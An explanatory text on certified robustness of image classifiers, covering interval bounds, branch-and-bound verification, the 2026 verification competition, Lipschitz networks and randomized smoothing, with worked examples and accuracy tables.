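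Among the 17 classifiers, those that were more accurate on unaltered photographs or under attack did not agree more closely with people, though with so few classifiers only a strong link would have been detectable. Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, so their results don't show that adversarial training moves a classifier away from human judgement. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests the opposite, because people tended to agree with the robust network on pictures that it and an ordinary network classified differently.

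## Classifiers whose stability can be proved

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. *Certified accuracy* is a lower limit. It is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change in the stated set can alter the label.

### Carrying intervals through a network

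The simplest kind of proof replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it. Suppose a network takes two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and has two units. The first unit calculates x₁ + x₂. The second calculates x₁ − x₂ and returns zero if the result is negative. The lead of "cat" over "dog" is the first output minus the second, minus 0.7. Both pixel values start at 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1.

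| | Unaltered | Calculated interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| First unit | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lead of "cat" | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The lower end of the last interval is the first unit's lowest value, minus the second unit's highest, minus 0.7, or 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1. Since this is negative, the intervals don't prove that the answer stays "cat", even though no allowed change can bring the lead below 0.1. The calculated bound is too low because the two extremes can't occur together. The first unit falls to 0.8 only when both pixel values are 0.4, and then the second unit returns 0. With a budget of 0.05, the same calculation gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.1, which proves that the answer stays "cat".

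The slack in the intervals multiplies as layers are added. Suppose that each layer turns two numbers a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two such layers give back exactly a and b. Yet each layer makes the calculated intervals √2 times as wide, because the calculation ignores that both numbers came from the same inputs. After 20 layers the outputs equal the original numbers, but the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

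### Training for narrow intervals

Intervals therefore prove almost nothing about an ordinary deep network, so researchers usually train the network to keep them narrow. In the two-unit example, the loss is 0.55 on the unaltered picture and 0.64 under the worst allowed change. Calculating the loss from the lower end of the interval gives 0.74. Interval training lowers this figure, which is never below the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss found by a search, which is at most 0.64 and may be less. Once the interval figure drops below 0.69, the picture is guaranteed to be classified correctly under every allowed change.

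Each weight widens the next interval in proportion to its absolute value, so training on the interval loss pushes the network towards weights that add little width. This limits what the network can compute and makes it less accurate. Newer methods reduce this effect by training on a mixture of the interval loss and the loss on images altered by an attack.

### Splitting the problem into cases

One can also remove the slack after training by treating cases separately. In the example, the slack comes from the second unit. If x₁ is at most x₂, the unit returns 0 and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is larger, the unit returns x₁ − x₂ and the lead is 2x₂ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1. The two cases cover every allowed change, so none of them changes the label from "cat".

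This method is exact if carried to the end, because each case then yields either a proof or a real failure. But the number of cases can double with every unit whose sign is uncertain, so 300 such units could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Verification programs therefore use *branch and bound*. They calculate a bound for a whole case, drop the case if the bound settles it, and split it only if it doesn't. They also use tighter bounds than plain intervals. Many programs enclose each unit's output between two straight lines that depend on the inputs, which in the example raises the lowest possible lead from −0.1 to 0.

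Thirteen programs took part in this year's verification competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The main track had 3,373 tasks, many of them about aircraft, power grids or text instead of pictures. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182 others, which left about 6% of the tasks open. A deliberately minimal entry ran a PGD search followed by straight-line bounds without any case-splitting. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. (It also ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.)

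The image classifiers in the competition ranged from vision transformers with about 70,000 weights to an ImageNet network with 138 million. The ImageNet network came with only 18 tasks, and the easiest of them allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers were cut-down models that classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their tasks allowed changes of just 1/255.

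Kaulen also trained six networks with a mixed interval loss and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The table covers the four CIFAR-10 networks.

| l-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
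| 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At the smaller budget, we can't tell which network is more robust. The wider network's true figure could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, even though nearly 17 days of computing went into its undecided pictures alone.

At 8/255, the standard network's proved accuracy is 35.5% and its true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, so better proofs would hardly raise the proved figure. The best adversarially trained network still gets 75% right under AutoAttack at the same budget. Training for provability has produced a network that really is easier to fool than the best one without a proof.

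A proof by computer also depends on the program being correct. Eight of the thirteen programs returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the program in fourth place returned 94 such results. Some tasks exist only to catch these errors, for example tasks with hidden failures that PGD rarely finds. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round at every step. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to produce proofs that another program can check.

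### Layers that cannot magnify a change

Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated in 2013 that AlexNet could magnify a change by at most about 790,000 times. Such a limit gives a guarantee. If the lead can't change by more than K times the l2 norm of a perturbation, a lead of L is safe against every perturbation shorter than L/K. For AlexNet, a lead of 1 would be guaranteed safe only against perturbations shorter than about a millionth. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that multiplying the limits of separate layers can give a very loose result, much as with intervals.

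To fix this, they build the network from layers whose limit is exactly 1, so that the product is 1 at any depth. The main layer rotates or mirrors its list of numbers without changing the list's length. The sum-and-difference layer that loosened the intervals is of this kind, so it adds no slack here. People call such designs *Lipschitz networks*, after the mathematical term for the limit. Proving their stability takes almost no extra computation since, as Brau and colleagues point out, a single run of the network yields both the answer and its guarantee.

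This restriction is severe because two pictures that are close together must get similar scores. The network therefore can't turn a faint pattern into a confident answer, even when the pattern is a good guide to the label. Until recently these networks were small and did badly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues found a way to keep the layers length-preserving during training with less computation, and built a network with two billion weights.

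### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. At the time, exact methods had not got beyond networks with about 100,000 units. Their method turns any classifier f into a new one, g, which answers with the majority vote of f over noisy copies of the picture:

g(x) = the class c for which P[ f(x + η) = c ] is highest

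Here η is random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the most common class gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. (If the runner-up's share q is also known, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)) can be larger.) Suppose that "cat" gets 99% of the votes with σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the answer is safe up to an l2 norm of about 1.16. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is just over 5 of the 255 steps per value.

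The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the cat, and a perturbation moves the centre of this cloud. It changes the most votes when all the "dog" votes lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. With 1% of the votes for "dog", this boundary is 2.33σ from the centre. A perturbation of norm 1 moves the cloud 2σ closer, which leaves 0.33σ, and "cat" still gets 63% of the votes. At norm 1.16 the boundary runs through the centre and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the errors can lose more votes, whatever the shape of f's boundary. They also prove that the vote share alone cannot justify a larger radius.

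Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from a picture to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. For the vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance.

### How many votes it takes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, but it can be estimated by running f on many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that is at least 99.9% likely to be correct. If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "cat", the radius shrinks only from 1.16 to about 1.15. With just 100 votes, 99 of them for "cat", it shrinks to 0.67. The guarantee is slightly weaker than an ordinary proof because the sample for each picture has up to a 0.1% chance of being misleading.

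Certifying a large radius takes many copies, even when every vote is for "cat": about 5,000 for a radius of 3σ, 220,000 for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ.

Classifying a photograph takes fewer copies than certifying the answer. If the vote is too close to call, the procedure abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker could raise these rates, since a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie. The classifier may then often abstain, although it does not give a wrong answer.

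### What training on noise contributes

Cohen and colleagues trained the base network f on noisy copies of the labelled pictures, which is one of the oldest kinds of augmentation. Without such training, a network would often vote wrongly, because noise with σ = 0.5 makes a picture look very unlike an ordinary photograph. But noise training alone had left some networks, such as Robey and colleagues' network, easy to fool.

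The guarantee comes from the vote and the theorem, and the theorem holds however f was built or trained. A network that labels every picture "frog" would get the largest radius that the number of copies allows. Training on noisy pictures matters because it makes more of the votes correct, so more pictures get a guarantee for the right label, with a larger radius.

The classifier doesn't need to be trained on noisy images. In a later version of the method, an image generator trained to handle noise first cleans each copy, and an off-the-shelf classifier then votes on the cleaned pictures. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured a certified accuracy of 64.4% on ImageNet for this combination at an l2 budget of 0.5.

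Augmentation can still improve such a system. The cleaned pictures differ slightly from real ones. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that made this difference most harmful, then trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. On 100 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was 74%, compared with 68% after training on pictures cleaned of random noise. With so few photographs, some of the gain could be luck, but the method also did better at all five larger budgets they tested.

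### Does random sampling fail in many dimensions?

Sutton and colleagues criticise methods that use random noise to ensure or certify robustness, citing the method of Cohen and colleagues as one of three examples. They found that random noise almost never caused the failures that their chosen perturbations did. They conclude that noise-based methods are inefficient in high dimensions, because even if a classifier is easy to fool on a given picture, one would need exponentially many noisy copies of that picture to expect a single misclassification.

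The calculation is right, but the vote can be reliable even if no misclassified copy is found. Suppose f makes an error at a distance of 0.1 from the cat image, and none of 100,000 noisy copies hits that point. An attacker can move the image to that exact point and fool f. But g then votes over noisy copies of the moved image, and f still classifies nearly all of them as "cat", because errors too rare to appear in the sample are also too rare to change the majority. The number of votes, not the number of pixel values, determines how precisely one can estimate the share p.

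The objection does hold against anyone who treats the noisy copies as a test of f itself, because f remains as easy to fool as before. High dimension also matters when the guarantee must cover changes to every pixel. Changing each of n values by ε gives an l2 norm of ε√n, so a radius of 1.16 covers about 5 steps per value on a CIFAR-10 picture but less than one step on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures stay recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger σ and radius. Converting l2 guarantees in this way has still produced some of the best l-infinity guarantees, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

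Accuracy is a bigger problem than the number of votes. Sun, Mao and Vechev measured how the noise level affects an off-the-shelf classifier on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at different l2 budgets.

| Noise σ | No perturbation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 4.9% |

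Weak noise gives accurate votes but can't certify large radii. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.8. Stronger noise can certify larger radii, but it hides the object. Sun, Mao and Vechev therefore let a second network choose the noise level for each picture, and certify that choice with a separate vote so that an attacker can't change it unnoticed. On ImageNet, their best version's certified accuracy was 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. Fixed noise of σ = 0.5 did slightly better at the smaller radius but certified nothing at the larger one.

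### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives some of the highest recent results. The l-infinity figures are for Kaulen's standard networks, the Lipschitz figures come from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing figures come from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Pictures | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, l-infinity | Interval training, case-splitting | 83.5% | 66.0% |
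| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | Interval training, case-splitting | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14, l2 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42, l2 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, l2 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0, l2 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14, l2 | Lipschitz network | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0, l2 | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | 22.4% |
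| ImageNet | 0.5, l2 | Smoothing | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0, l2 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 3.0, l2 | Smoothing | 68% | 29% |

Progress on ImageNet has been fast. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs at a budget of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. The smoothing figures are rough because they come from 100 ImageNet photographs and 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. The 74% figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

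Smoothing certifies more pictures on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. This is probably partly because an l2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by 2.3 steps in a CIFAR-10 picture but by only a third of a step in a 224-pixel photograph. The ImageNet system also used a much larger classifier and generator.

Lipschitz networks do well on CIFAR-10 when the allowed alterations are small, but are far behind smoothing on ImageNet. Their advantage is that they need less computation. On a fast graphics card, certifying one CIFAR-10 picture by smoothing took Sun, Mao and Vechev 14 seconds with a single noise level and 23 seconds with their own method. A smoothed classifier must also run its base network many times for every answer, even when no guarantee is needed.

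On CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, the best adversarially trained network classifies 87% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, compared with a certified accuracy of 63% for a classifier whose stability can be proved. A user who needs a proof must also accept fewer correct answers on unaltered pictures.

### Guarantees in fog

All of these guarantees cover small sets of alterations. Fog that lightens every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 has an l2 norm of 5.5, far larger than any budget in the table. Guarantees for changes in viewpoint are even smaller, except for networks built for exact stability under shifts. One group of tasks in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

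A foggy picture can have its own guarantee, centred on the foggy version. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) calculated the average certified radius of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained by three methods, on pictures with the 15 standard corruptions. They counted the radius as zero when the classifier was wrong.

The radius held up fairly well under noise, pixelation and compression, but fell sharply under fog, frost, snow and changes of brightness or contrast. It dropped by as much as 54% between unaltered pictures and the most severely corrupted ones. To check that this wasn't peculiar to the test set, the researchers added single wave patterns with an l2 norm of 4. The average radius stayed high for the finest waves but was always below 0.3 for the broad and medium ones.

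Networks trained for robustness without a guarantee remained accurate on these pictures, so the pictures were still recognisable. Noise training is probably part of the cause, since Yin and colleagues had found the same weakness in noise-trained networks that didn't use a vote. It can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers trained with interval bounds also did badly under these corruptions.

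Sun, Mehra and colleagues propose more augmentation as a remedy. Their method, FourierMix, alters the low and high spatial frequencies of each training picture in similar proportion, blends the results much as AugMix does, and trains the network to give consistent answers. Smoothed classifiers trained this way kept larger guarantees on corrupted pictures than those trained with earlier kinds of augmentation.

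A guarantee can also apply to a wrong answer. If fog causes the network to classify 99% of the noisy copies of a cat photo as "dog", the vote returns "dog" with the same guaranteed radius of 1.16.
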